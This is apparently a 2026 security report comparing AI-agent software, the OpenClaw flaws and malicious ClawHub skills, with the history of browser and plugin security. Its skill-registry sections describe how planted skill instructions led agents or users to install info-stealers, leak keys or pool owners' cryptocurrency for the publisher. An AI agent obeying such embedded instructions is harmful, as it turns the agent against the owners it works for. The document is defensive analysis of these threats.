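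Coverage was highest for flaws that were already well known. For the eleven AI-related flaws on CISA's list, 94% of the possible checks existed. Expel expects scanner companies to respond fastest to flaws that get a lot of attention. A check written after news of an attack can protect other owners but not the first victims.

Companies with thousands of pending updates also have to decide which to install first, and they often use a score that predicts each flaw's chance of being attacked within 30 days. CVE-2026-25253, OpenClaw's best-known flaw, had a score of 8% in Expel's report. *Certifying Ghosts* found that 42% of flaws attacked within a day of publication had scores below 10%. A company that fixed only high-scoring flaws would have left these low-scoring ones open.

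### When no fix is available

Some flaws stay open because nobody has released a fix. More than 150 Glasswing findings had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy without a public update, though some may have unannounced fixes. Long waits are common elsewhere too. The typical fix in the Zero Day Initiative's records took more than 90 days.

Owners can still protect themselves by limiting access. For Langflow, Sysdig recommends putting a firewall or a separate login in front of the server, and blocking the vulnerable function if no fixed version is available. Clark recommends that PraisonAI owners stop using the old server program, because its replacement accepts only local connections by default. These measures also protect against flaws that nobody has reported yet.

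Both reports also advise owners to replace keys and passwords that an attacker could have copied. A Langflow owner who installed the fix on 20 March would have closed the flaw, but any keys stolen on 18 March would have kept working until the owner cancelled them.

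## Malicious add-ons in skill registries and extension stores

An attacker can publish an add-on that looks useful, wait for people to install it, and steal the keys on their computers without exploiting a flaw in the agent software. A skill's instructions become part of the model's input, and its scripts run with the agent's access to files and accounts. Because skills are designed to work this way, there may be no defect for a defender to find first or for a maintainer to patch.

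The race between attackers and defenders starts when the attacker uploads the add-on. If people install it at a rate of $i$ per day and the registry removes it after $T$ days, about $iT$ people have installed it by then. Effective screening before publication would reduce $T$ to zero. After publication, company scanners that look for CVEs will usually miss a malicious skill because it has no CVE.

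### The early 2026 wave on ClawHub

To publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill registry, a person needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Nobody verified publishers' identities, so the attackers looked like other new publishers.

OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) dates the first known malicious upload to 27 January. A much larger batch followed between 31 January and 2 February. The researchers found their first malicious skill within minutes of looking, because many of the harmful commands were in plain text in the first paragraph of the instructions.

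The security company Koi (2026) found the same campaign by checking all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. Its researcher Oren Yomtov checked them with his own OpenClaw assistant and then validated each finding. Koi found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to come from the campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The 335 skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube downloaders, automatic updaters and other popular add-ons. Their instructions required the user to install another program first. They sent Windows users to a password-protected archive, which antivirus programs can't easily scan. Mac users had to paste a command into a terminal, which installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, login keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

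The other six skills used different methods. Two contained a working search tool for a betting market, with a hidden line of code that gave the attacker control of the machine whenever someone ran a search. One was a weather tool that sent OpenClaw's file of secret keys to an outside address.

Nobody has a reliable count of victims. OpenSourceMalware found almost 7,000 downloads of skills from the most active account, hightower6eu, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the attackers inflated download counts to make their skills look popular. Some people who downloaded a skill would also have ignored its instruction to install something else.

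The skills seem to have stayed on ClawHub for a few days to more than a week. hightower6eu's larger batch started to appear on 31 January. ClawHub had deleted the account by OpenSourceMalware's last dated update, on 3 February, but most of the skills were still in the project's public copy of the registry on GitHub. Security Affairs' *MoltBot Skills exploited to distribute 400+ malware packages in days* reported that ClawHub's maintainer had admitted the registry could not be secured.

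### Why the counts differ

Later counts of malicious skills on ClawHub range from 76 to 1,184. The highest comes from the Chinese security company Antiy, whose report *ClawHavoc* attributes the skills to twelve accounts. The lowest comes from *Technical Report* (2026), which includes only skills that its researchers had time to confirm by hand. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) used a new detection tool to pick out 2,473 suspicious skills, then ran and manually reviewed them. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) published the registry's own automated verdicts.

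| Source | Date of count or data | Skills examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | About 1 February | 2,857 | 341 |
| Antiy | 5 February | Unknown | At least 1,184 |
| Koi | 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 |
| *Technical Report* | Unknown | A past copy of ClawHub | 76 |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 20 April | 66,157 | 627 |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 | 206 |

Much of the variation comes from copies. The hightower6eu account alone published 28 versions of one fake updater. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 real malicious skills from ClawHub, and 86.3% of them relied on a fake prerequisite. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), Yang, Ying and colleagues removed duplicates from that collection and judged 148 of the remaining 193 skills to be malicious.

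Researchers also disagree about what counts as malicious. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 and agreed that 95 were malicious. They classified the rest as suspicious, risky or harmless, in some cases because the skill had a dangerous feature but no sign of bad intent.

*From Instructions to Exploits* found 354 malicious skills from the account hightower6eu in its April data, and reported that they were all gone by 15 July. But OpenSourceMalware had already counted exactly 354 from that account in early February, when it noted that ClawHub had deleted the account. The April data may have come from a copy that kept deleted skills, such as the one on GitHub. If so, the dates don't show how long the skills were available on ClawHub itself.

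### How ClawHub screens skills

Within about a week of the first reports, ClawHub began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs the skill into an archive and calculates a fingerprint of its contents. If VirusTotal has not analysed that archive before, it runs a scan in which a language model reads the skill's instructions and scripts and summarises what they would do.

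ClawHub automatically approves skills that the model classifies as benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones but leaves them available, and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily. According to the announcement, scanning would not catch everything, because instructions in ordinary language don't match any virus signature.

By the end of May, ClawHub was using three kinds of scanner. VirusTotal checks for known malware, a set of fixed rules detects dangerous patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector checks whether a skill requests more power than it needs. A separate language model then combines their results with information about the publisher to produce a final verdict.

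The scanners rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, found that 81.9% of the skills with any warning had a warning from only one scanner. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. No scanner had flagged 50 of them, so ClawHub must have relied on other information, such as the publisher's record.

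This is a good reason to use several scanners, but it doesn't show how many malicious skills all of them missed. The final verdict is automated and partly depends on the scanners' results. *MalSkills* (2026) gives some outside evidence, reporting 262 manually confirmed and previously undisclosed malicious skills in ClawHub and two other registries that said they screened submissions.

### Instructions in plain language

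Traditional antivirus programs can miss a malicious skill because they look for harmful code, and the skill may contain none. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a "Yahoo Finance" skill from hightower6eu that no antivirus program flagged. Its archive contained almost no code, only directions for downloading malware from elsewhere. VirusTotal's language model identified those directions as dangerous.

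Yang and colleagues measured this difference using attacks written mostly in ordinary language. With fixed rules alone, Cisco's skill-scanner caught 7.5% of them and SkillSpector caught 11.8%. Adding a language model raised those rates to 96.8% and 64.5%.

Language models also make mistakes after detecting an attack. Two of the detectors in the study let a model inspect the files and decide what matters. In tests with three models, these detectors missed malicious skills 589 times. In 475 of those cases (81%), the model had identified the harmful behaviour but dismissed it as harmless or outside its task.

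Some harmful skills need no malware at any stage. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May and found five harmful skills that the registry had not blocked (Fadilpašić, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, 25 June 2026). One skill instructed agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet. The publisher could then buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any, and sell it when outsiders mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

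Another of the five, money-radar, offered financial advice but sent users to products through links that paid the publisher a commission. It differs from an ordinary shopping assistant in whether the user knows who is paying for the advice. A scanner would have trouble detecting that difference, since both fetch a list of products and recommend some of them.

### Code and content fetched after approval

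A registry can examine only what a publisher submits. In February, soon after ClawHub introduced VirusTotal scanning, OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* described 40 skills that had passed the scans. Their instructions told users to install a tool from a convincing copy of an official OpenClaw site, which hosted the malware. The hosting company took the site down by 9 February. This stopped all 40 skills from delivering the malware and required no action by ClawHub.

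Daily scans don't solve this problem if the skill stays the same but the content it loads from a website changes. The publisher of money-radar could replace the recommended products at any time by editing a file on an outside server. An attacker could use the same setup to serve harmless content during a review and malware later.

The older methods also kept working. Two of Unit 42's five skills, both published on 17 May, used almost the same fake prerequisite as the February campaign, with a new server and a new program for stealing data. One had passed ClawHub's audit and the other had no verdict. A third skill, omnicogg, had its malicious command at the start of a text file padded with 22 MB of meaningless characters, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had publicly described that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

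OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. This means omnicogg stayed available for about two months after defenders had publicly warned about it.

### Updates to a trusted package

An attacker can also publish a harmless add-on, wait for people to rely on it and then change it. The best-known example among MCP servers is postmark-mcp, a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. It let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Someone outside the company had copied Postmark's open-source code and released it under a similar name.

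The package's early versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that secretly copied every outgoing email to an address the publisher controlled. Koi described the change publicly about a week later, and the publisher then deleted the package. At the time, people were downloading it about 1,500 times a week. Koi estimated that 300 organisations used it, but that figure depends on an assumption about how many downloads led to regular use.

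Permission limits like AgentBound's would not have stopped the copying, because the extra copy went through the same mail service. A scan of the first version would have found nothing. To catch the change, someone had to compare the new version with the old one or notice an unfamiliar recipient in the mail records. Deleting the package from npm left it running wherever people had already installed it.

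### The cost of stricter screening

A registry that blocks more malicious skills usually blocks more benign ones too. Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. ClawHub's own rules flagged no benign skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. Skill-vetter, a community tool that no registry in the study used, performed best overall. With the language model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of benign ones.

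Even that error rate would cause trouble in a large registry. Suppose ClawHub has 67,000 skills, of which 200 are malicious. At the same rates, skill-vetter would catch 186 of the malicious skills and block about 4,200 benign ones, or roughly 23 benign skills for every malicious one. The real ratio could be higher or lower, because the benign skills in the test were not a random sample of ClawHub.

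Many false alarms come from features that useful skills need. One detector blocked a phone-call skill for sending its secret key to the company that had issued the key, which is how the skill logs in. Access to keys or local files accounted for 36% of the findings behind false alarms. A detector has to take the purpose of the access into account, and an attacker can make up a plausible one.

ClawHub reduces the harm to publishers by blocking only the skills with the worst verdicts and putting warnings on other flagged skills. At the end of May, 206 skills were rated malicious and 25,504 (37.8%) were rated suspicious. One of the suspicious skills, from a known OpenClaw maintainer, controlled a Roku television device. Its description didn't properly disclose its remote-control features, so the warning was reasonable even though the author meant no harm. But users may start to ignore warnings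 that appear on more than a third of all skills.

Correcting false alarms also takes up moderators' time. OpenClaw says its team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in one month of spring 2026. About 460 of these, nearly two-thirds, were requests for a new scan from authors whose skills the system had wrongly marked as suspicious. The system's error rate can't be calculated from these figures because OpenClaw doesn't say how many skills it flagged that month or how many authors accepted a wrong warning without appealing.

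### What Chrome's permissions were designed to stop

Browser extension stores have dealt with the same problem for much longer. A Chrome extension is a small program that can change web pages or read what the user does on them. Since 2009, Chrome has required each extension to list the permissions it needs and has kept extensions separate from the websites they work on.

Nicholas Carlini, Adrienne Porter Felt and David Wagner tested these protections in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (2012). They reviewed 100 extensions and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. The protections mostly stopped websites from attacking extensions directly, but did not stop attackers who could alter unencrypted network traffic. The researchers calculated that banning both scripts loaded over unencrypted connections and scripts written directly into an extension's pages would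 have prevented 47 of the 50 most severe vulnerabilities.

Google introduced both restrictions in 2012 with a new extension format and stopped supporting the old format in early 2014. The restrictions were effective against mistakes by honest programmers but much less so against malicious ones, because Chrome's designers had built the permission system mainly to limit the damage when an honest extension has a flaw. A malicious publisher can ask for permission to read every page. Many legitimate extensions, such as ad blockers, ask for the same permission, so users have little reason to be suspicious.

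Skills often lack even this protection. A skill normally has all the permissions of the agent that loads it, so a weather skill can read the same files as a backup skill. Separate permissions would have stopped Koi's weather tool from reading OpenClaw's keys, but they would not have stopped the skills that persuaded people to install malware themselves.

### Three years of malicious Chrome extensions

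*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google tried to keep malware out of the Chrome Web Store. Google's system, WebEval, ran each extension in a test browser, examined its code and checked the developer's history. Automated classifiers and human reviewers then used this information to decide which extensions to remove.

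Over three years, Google identified 9,523 malicious Chrome extensions, almost 10% of all those submitted. WebEval detected 96.5% of them, and Google removed half within 25 minutes of their creation. Koi's first audit found that a similar share of skills on ClawHub (12%) were malicious, but those were already available to users. The detection rate for Chrome may be too high, because it leaves out malicious extensions that nobody has discovered.

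Fewer than 100 extensions, about 1% of the malicious ones, escaped early detection, but they reached more than 50 million users, an average of over 500,000 each. The number of malicious add-ons in a registry is therefore a poor measure of harm. One popular add-on that a registry leaves up for a year may do more damage than hundreds of copies that it removes within minutes.

Screening also had little effect while attackers could install extensions without using the store. The store opened in December 2010, but Chrome on Windows did not block extensions from elsewhere until May 2014, and it still made exceptions for developers and companies. A year later, Google reported a 75% drop in requests for help with removing unwanted extensions. That is good evidence that the restriction helped, although help requests measure infections only indirectly, and Google was improving its screening at the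 same time.

Banning code that extensions fetch after approval took even longer. Google announced a third extension format in 2018 and released it in January 2021. The format requires an extension to include all the code it runs, so reviewers can examine it. But millions of people relied on older extensions, and Google didn't finish switching off the previous format until 2025. ClawHub could ban outside downloads sooner because it is new, but many legitimate skills need to install other programs.

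### Abuse that persists in extension stores

In December 2025, Koi described a group it called ShadyPanda, whose extensions had reached 4.3 million Chrome and Edge users over seven years. Some of the extensions were legitimate for years and earned good reviews before a 2024 update let the publisher run new code in users' browsers every hour. Browsers install extension updates automatically, which usually gets fixes to users quickly but here delivered the malicious version to everyone who had the old one installed.

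In February 2026, the security company LayerX reported 30 fake AI assistants in the Chrome store with more than 260,000 users. The extensions displayed a web page from the attacker's server as if it were part of the extension. This let the attacker change what users saw without submitting an update for review, much as the publisher of money-radar could change its recommendations. Some also read users' emails in Gmail.

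Removing an extension doesn't always stop its publisher. Koc and colleagues cite earlier research on browser stores, which found that many rule-breaking extensions resembled ones reviewers had already examined, and stayed available after researchers found them. ClawHub had the same problem when the fake prerequisite from February reappeared in May. Stores can search for close copies of known malware, which is much easier than recognising a new attack, but they still have to check updates to add-ons that have behaved well for years.

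## What browsers and their plugins went through

Browser makers had to deal with flaws in their own programs and with malicious extensions. A browser, like an agent, constantly processes material from strangers on a computer that holds its owner's private files. Browsers have done this for more than 20 years, so their history offers some evidence about which measures reduce attacks and how long those measures take to work.

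### Plugins that any web page could reach

A plugin was a separate program that a browser started to handle content it could not display itself. The Java plugin ran small programs written in Java. Adobe's Flash played animations, games and much of the web's video. ActiveX, which worked mainly in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, let a web page use software components installed on the visitor's Windows computer.

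Most personal computers had at least one of these plugins, so a single exploit could work on many machines. For years, any web page could start a plugin without asking the visitor. Plugins ran with the visitor's permissions, so an attacker who took one over could usually read the visitor's files and install malware. Each plugin had its own updates, and many people ignored them.

In 2006, the security researcher HD Moore fuzzed ActiveX components by feeding them malformed input. According to eWeek's *ActiveX Fuzzer Runs IE Through Security Mill*, his tool first listed every ActiveX component registered on the computer. Moore found more than 100 flaws in the components that came with Windows XP, and almost 100 more in those installed by popular programs such as Microsoft Office. Most only crashed the browser, but an attacker could exploit about a dozen remotely.

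Criminals without Moore's skills could buy an attack kit called WebAttacker from a Russian website for about $20, according to The Register's *ActiveX security faces storm before calm* (2006). One of its exploits used an ActiveX flaw that Microsoft had fixed in April, but in early August the exploit still worked on 12% to 15% of visitors' computers.

Java became the main target a few years later. About half of the exploit attempts that the antivirus company Kaspersky detected in 2012 targeted Java, as did about 90% in 2013. Oracle, which maintains Java, fixed more than 180 flaws in it in 2013. Criminals were already exploiting one of them, CVE-2013-0422, when Oracle released the fix in January, and the US government advised people to switch Java off in their browsers. Many people neither switched it off nor updated it. An HP report quoted in Trend Micro's *Developing Timeless Protection*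 lists CVE-2013-0422 and a Java flaw from 2012 among the most exploited flaws of 2014.

Attackers then moved on to Flash, which received more than 300 CVEs in 2015. That July, someone broke into Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments, and published about 400 GB of its files. The files included working exploits for Flash flaws that Adobe did not know about. Criminals added one of these exploits to their attack kits within about two days, before Adobe released a fix on 8 July. Adobe fixed two more flaws from the leak the following week. Hacking Team had kept the flaws secret, and Adobe might not have learned of them for years without the break-in.

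### The end of Java and Flash in the browser

Updates never caught up with the attacks on Java and Flash, and browser makers eventually stopped supporting both plugins. In September 2015, Chrome dropped the interface that the Java plugin used, and Firefox followed in March 2017. Oracle stopped including the plugin in Java in September 2018.

Flash lasted longer because so many websites depended on it. Chrome began to block it on most sites in December 2016. In July 2017, Adobe and the main browser makers announced that Flash would end in 2020. Adobe stopped supporting it on 31 December 2020 and blocked Flash content from running 12 days later. ActiveX survived longer than Flash. Microsoft left it out of its new Edge browser in 2015 but did not retire Internet Explorer, which still supported it, until 2022.

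Nearly five and a half years passed between the Hacking Team leak and the end of Flash, even though its dangers were well known. Flash could be removed only because browsers had added built-in support for video and animation, which let websites keep these features without the plugin.

### How people searched for browser flaws

Moore's work on ActiveX was part of the Month of Browser Bugs, a project in which Moore published a new browser flaw every day in July 2006. Schneier (2006), in *A Month of Browser Bugs*, counted 25 flaws in Internet Explorer, two each in Mozilla's browser and Safari, and one each in Opera and Konqueror. When a reader suggested that people had searched Internet Explorer more because it was popular, Schneier agreed and said one could not tell from the numbers which browser was safer.

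Moore found hundreds of flaws with five fuzzers, four of which were publicly available. The Register's *Daily flaws ratchet up debate* (2006) reports that Moore had warned browser makers that attackers could use such tools, and decided to publish because the browser makers seemed slow to respond. After the first week, someone in Russia emailed Moore to complain that he had revealed a flaw the sender had been exploiting. If the email was genuine, a defender and an attacker had independently found the same flaw.

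Moore also tested two versions of Opera. Version 8.5 failed in ten different ways, while 9.0 seemed solid. Since the same person tested both, this is fairly good evidence that the software had improved.

Browser makers later ran fuzzers on large numbers of their own machines and paid outsiders to report flaws. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of the Chrome and Firefox reward programmes.

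| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Rewards paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average reward | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in advisories that came from the programme | 28% | 24% |

The Chrome and Firefox reward programmes each cost about as much per day as one member of a browser security team, according to the researchers' estimate quoted in Network Computing. Few participants could have made a living from the rewards, and most who received one never received another. Chrome paid small amounts for most flaws and much more for a few, while Firefox paid a fixed price.

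These figures show that the rewards bought many reports at a low price, but they don't show how many attacks this prevented. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) argues that a report's value also depends on the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw before the browser maker's own staff fixed it.

Companies that use AI to look for flaws now take part in these programmes. AISLE, the company with the most credits among OpenClaw's early advisories, appears in Mozilla's *Firefox Bug Bounty Rewards* for early 2026. Chrome 159, released on 8 December 2026, contained 273 security fixes, including fixes for six critical flaws. A researcher at depthfirst, one of the two companies that found CVE-2026-25253 in OpenClaw, reported one of the six, and an Anthropic employee reported another. Google received the reports on all six 15 to 65 days before the release,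 according to the dates in its *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026). Google may keep the details of a flaw private until most users have the fix.

### Confining a web page

Searching for flaws makes each one harder for attackers to find, but a browser can also limit what an attacker gains from a flaw that nobody has reported. Older browsers ran as a single program with the user's full rights, so an error in the code that displayed an image could expose every file the user could open.

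*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes how Google's engineers divided Chrome into two main parts. The rendering engine reads the web page, runs its code and draws the result. It works in a sandbox, a set of operating-system restrictions that stop the engine from reading or changing the user's files. The browser kernel has access to files and the network, and the rendering engine can use them only by sending requests to the kernel.

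Even a website's small icon goes through both the kernel and the rendering engine. The kernel downloads the icon but passes it to the rendering engine to decode, because a malicious file might exploit an error in the decoder. The rendering engine returns a plain grid of coloured pixels. If a file does exploit such an error, the attacker gains control only of the rendering engine.

To estimate how much this design would help, Barth and colleagues examined 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed in one year. Of these, 54 would let an attacker run any code. In Chrome's design, 38 of those 54 (70%) would have been inside the sandbox and 11 in the kernel. The researchers could not place the other five, four of them because they involved ActiveX. Eight of the 11 kernel flaws came from failing to check a request before passing it to the operating system, so more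 sandboxing would not have helped with them.

People who worked on the design estimated the 70% figure from flaws in other browsers. But Finifter and colleagues later found that Firefox, which did not yet have a similar sandbox, had far more critical flaws than Chrome. They attribute the difference to the two browsers' designs. A similar mistake could be critical in Firefox but less serious in Chrome, where an attacker would gain less from it.

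The first version had large gaps. Plugins ran outside the sandbox with the user's full rights because existing ones would not work otherwise. A flaw in Flash could therefore still expose the whole computer. An attacker who took over the rendering engine could also read the browser's saved passwords and act as the user on any website.

Google closed these gaps slowly. It moved Flash into a sandbox in 2012, and in 2018 it gave each website a separate sandboxed process, according to madaidan's *Firefox and Chromium*. By 2026, every part of Chromium except the central browser process ran in a sandbox, according to Chromium's *Security for Agents*, a guide for AI agents that search the browser's code for flaws.

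### Updates that install themselves

Chrome also changed how people received fixes by checking for updates every five hours, installing them in the background and applying them the next time the user opened the browser. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) used Google's web server logs to compare this method with others.

| Browser | How users got an update | Highest share on the new version after 21 days |
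|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Automatically, at the next restart | 97% |
| Firefox | One click | 85% |
| Safari | Through the Mac's general update program | 53% |
| Opera | By installing the browser again | 24% |

Firefox's updates spread faster than Chrome's in the first five days, probably because Firefox asked people to restart. Chrome's updates had no effect until the user restarted the browser, and some people left it open for weeks. Safari's later updates required a recent version of the Mac operating system and spread even more slowly than the table shows. Only 33% of users had the new Safari version after 21 days.

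Chrome was a few months old at the time, and people who choose a new browser may be unusually willing to restart it. One of the researchers also worked for Google. But the gap between Chrome's 97% and Opera's 24% is too large for either fact to explain much of it, and updating Opera required the user to make about ten decisions.

The number of new flaws found each year in browser plugins more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, but browser updates did not cover plugins. Google solved this problem for Flash in 2010 by including it in Chrome, so that Chrome's updater kept both up to date.

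### Browser zero-days that remain

Attackers still find flaws in browsers before defenders do. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 zero-days of all kinds that attackers used in 2025. Less than 10% were in browsers, so eight at most. Google's earlier counts for browsers were 17 in 2023 and 11 in 2024.

Charrier and colleagues think this fall suggests that stronger browser defences are working, but add that attackers have become better at hiding. The methods they observed support the first explanation. Every attack that escaped a browser's sandbox in 2025 went through the operating system or the graphics hardware rather than a general flaw in the sandbox itself. One combined a flaw in Chrome's rendering engine with two in graphics software. In 2006, a criminal could buy a working browser attack for $20. Now, companies that sell surveillance tools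 to governments are among the main users of browser exploits.

The fall may not have continued into 2026. By 10 November, attackers had used eight zero-days in Chrome alone, according to Kovacs's *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (2026). Google received an anonymous report of the eighth on 6 November and released a fix within four days. An earlier one, from the spring, worked only if the attacker had already taken over the rendering engine, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Zero-Day Vulnerability in Google Chrome* (2026). The attacker therefore needed at least one other flaw.

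Eight is far fewer than the 273 fixes in a single December update. Defenders evidently find most of the browser flaws that become known, but after two decades of searching they still do not find all the ones useful to attackers before attackers do.

### The quiet period after a release

People usually find a program's most obvious ordinary bugs soon after its release, then find fewer over time. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) tested whether security flaws follow the same pattern, using 700 releases of 38 popular products, including Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari. For each release, it compared $p_0$, the time until someone published the first exploitable flaw, with $p_1$, the time from the first flaw to the second.

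$p_0$ was longer than $p_1$ for 431 of the 700 releases (62%). It would have been longer about half of the time if people found flaws at random and at a constant rate, and less often if they found the obvious flaws first. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days. The team calls this quiet period a honeymoon and suggests that attackers need time to become familiar with new software.

Old code shortened the quiet period, since someone who already knew it had less to learn. Of the first flaws, 77% also affected an earlier version of the same product, so most had existed for some time before anyone published them.

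The effect is real but moderate, since 62% is not far above half. The median ratio of $p_0$ to $p_1$ is less reliable. The paper gives 1.54 for all releases, but 1.23 for open-source products and 1.48 for the others, and an overall median should normally lie between the medians of the two groups. About a fifth of the first flaws were public before the release that contained them came out. Taking these into account reduces the median wait to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, so the typical release had no quiet period. All the dates are publication dates, so an attacker could have used a flaw secretly during the quiet months.

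### Firefox's rapid releases

If unfamiliar code is harder to attack, changing a program often might protect it. Researchers could test this after June 2011, when Mozilla began releasing a new version of Firefox every six weeks. On average, each version added 290,000 lines of code and removed 160,000. Mozilla also kept a slower-changing version for large organisations, adding new features about once a year and only important security fixes in between.

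*Moving Targets*, by Clark, Collis and colleagues, compared the rapid version with the slow one. While both were available, people disclosed 465 flaws that affected the rapid version and 420 that affected the slow one. About 90% of the 465 were in code that the two versions shared, and the other 45 affected only the rapid version. Only five of those 45 became public during the six weeks when the release that introduced them was current.

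This is good evidence that rapid releases did not quickly expose Firefox users to many more known flaws. It's weaker evidence that the new code was safe, because searchers had only six weeks to find a flaw in a release before the next one replaced it. The study counted flaws found after that as belonging to older code. Across both versions, the average number of flaws disclosed every six weeks rose from 22 before the change to 30 after it. Most of those flaws were in old code, and the numbers varied widely from one period to the next.

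Clark and colleagues think attackers had trouble keeping up with the changes. Squarefree's blog post *Rapid releases and security* gives a different reason why rapid releases may have helped. Developers who missed a deadline had to wait only six weeks for the next one, so they were less tempted to rush in unfinished features, and security reviewers could start earlier.

### Whether agent software had a quiet period

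By the definition in the 2010 study, OpenClaw had a quiet period. Steinberger released it in November 2025, and the maintainers published the first advisories in the main series on 31 January 2026, between 62 and 91 days later. Over the next 17 days, the average wait for a new advisory was six hours, so the first wait was more than 200 times as long.

But this probably had little to do with how long it takes to learn the code. Few people had heard of the program in November, while the products in the 2010 study were already popular. When Ethiack examined OpenClaw, its AI tool confirmed a serious flaw in under two hours. OpenClaw's quiet period seems to have ended almost as soon as the program became famous.

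Flaws in obscure programs can go unreported for much longer. No defender is known to have reported MONAI Label's flaw in the two years before an attacker's AI agents found it, and the agents didn't need months of practice with the software.

Frequent changes may also protect agent software less than they seemed to protect Firefox. OpenClaw changes daily, too fast for a person to keep up, but an AI tool can read each new version and concentrate on the lines that just changed, which nobody else has had time to check. Nobody has repeated the Firefox study with AI tools, so the size of this effect is unknown.

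### Agents and browsers, point by point

| | Browsers and plugins | Agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of scrutiny | Researchers took years to develop good tools | AI tools produced hundreds of valid reports on OpenClaw within months |
| Privileges | Plugins had the user's full rights, while a modern web page has very few | Agents often have the owner's full rights, plus access to online accounts |
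| Isolation | Page code runs in a sandbox by default | Commands can run in a container, but many owners do not use one |
| Updates | Mostly automatic | Automatic for hosted services, but often left to the owner elsewhere |
| Suppliers | A few companies | Thousands of projects, and tens of thousands of skills and MCP servers |
| Removing the dangerous feature | Browsers replaced plugins with safer built-in features | Removing an agent's ability to act would defeat its purpose |

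Agent software has a clear advantage because defenders started searching it thoroughly within months. Flash was nearly 20 years old when the Hacking Team leak revealed how many of its flaws were in private hands. Defenders of agent software can also use tools and methods that took the browser makers years to develop. Attackers benefit from the same progress, and they can choose programs that nobody is defending.

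The way browsers update is probably the easiest thing to copy. Microsoft could repair Copilot for every customer at once, which is faster than Chrome's method. Software that people run themselves could update in the background as Chrome does, although a server that runs a company's workflows is harder to restart than a browser. Duebendorfer and Frei note that large companies had asked for fixes on a fixed schedule so that they could plan and test, but argue that browsers should receive fixes immediately because attackers can reach them so easily. The same argument applies to a Langflow server that is open to the internet. It applies less well to skills, since automatic updates would also deliver a malicious new version.

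The number of suppliers is a harder problem. Adobe and a few browser makers could agree on a date to end Flash, and nearly every website had to comply. No similar group controls agent software, and most of the organisations that received Shaikh and Montaruli's reports left the problem to someone else. The organisations that maintain MCP or run large registries could still change the defaults for many projects, such as by requiring a login. But old copies would keep running, as ActiveX did in companies that relied on it.

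Some dangerous features of agents can be removed, as Flash was from browsers. OpenClaw's maintainers stopped the Control UI from connecting to a new gateway without confirmation, and PraisonAI's newer server accepts only local connections by default. Owners lost almost no useful functionality from either change.

### What a browser can refuse

The comparison fails mainly because a browser can identify requests that a web page should never make. Before Chrome's first public release, Barth and colleagues discovered that a malicious document could make the rendering engine request the contents of any address, including files on the user's computer. The browser kernel blocked the requests for local files, even though its designers had not known about the flaw. It could do this without recognising the attack because an ordinary web page has no legitimate reason to read those files.

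The kernel allowed the document's requests to other websites because legitimate pages constantly load images and other material from other sites. The sandbox could not stop attacks that looked the same as normal use.

Most attacks on an agent look like normal use. An owner may want the agent to open a tax return, send a file to a stranger or run a program it has just downloaded, so a fixed rule can't simply block these actions. Whether an action should be allowed depends on why the agent is taking it, and that reason may come from text an attacker wrote.

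Chrome's handling of file uploads offers a partial solution. A web page can't choose a file from the user's computer. The browser kernel opens a window where the user picks one, and that choice lets the page upload only that file. An agent could work similarly for simple jobs. If the owner selects a folder of invoices and asks the agent to rename them, ordinary code could limit the agent's access to that folder, whatever the invoices contain.

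This works when the owner knows in advance what the job requires. If the owner asks the agent to find out why a customer is upset and fix the problem, the customer's messages determine which files matter and what has to be done. The owner must then go back to approving each step.

Even browsers have trouble when they handle a stranger's material alongside the user's accounts. *"The Web/Local" Boundary Is Fuzzy*, a study of Chrome's process-based sandboxing, points out that services such as Dropbox connect a person's web account to files on their computer. An attacker who controlled the rendering engine could therefore threaten local files through the web account without breaking the sandbox. Giving each website its own process made this much harder, because a stranger's page could no longer easily reach another site's data.

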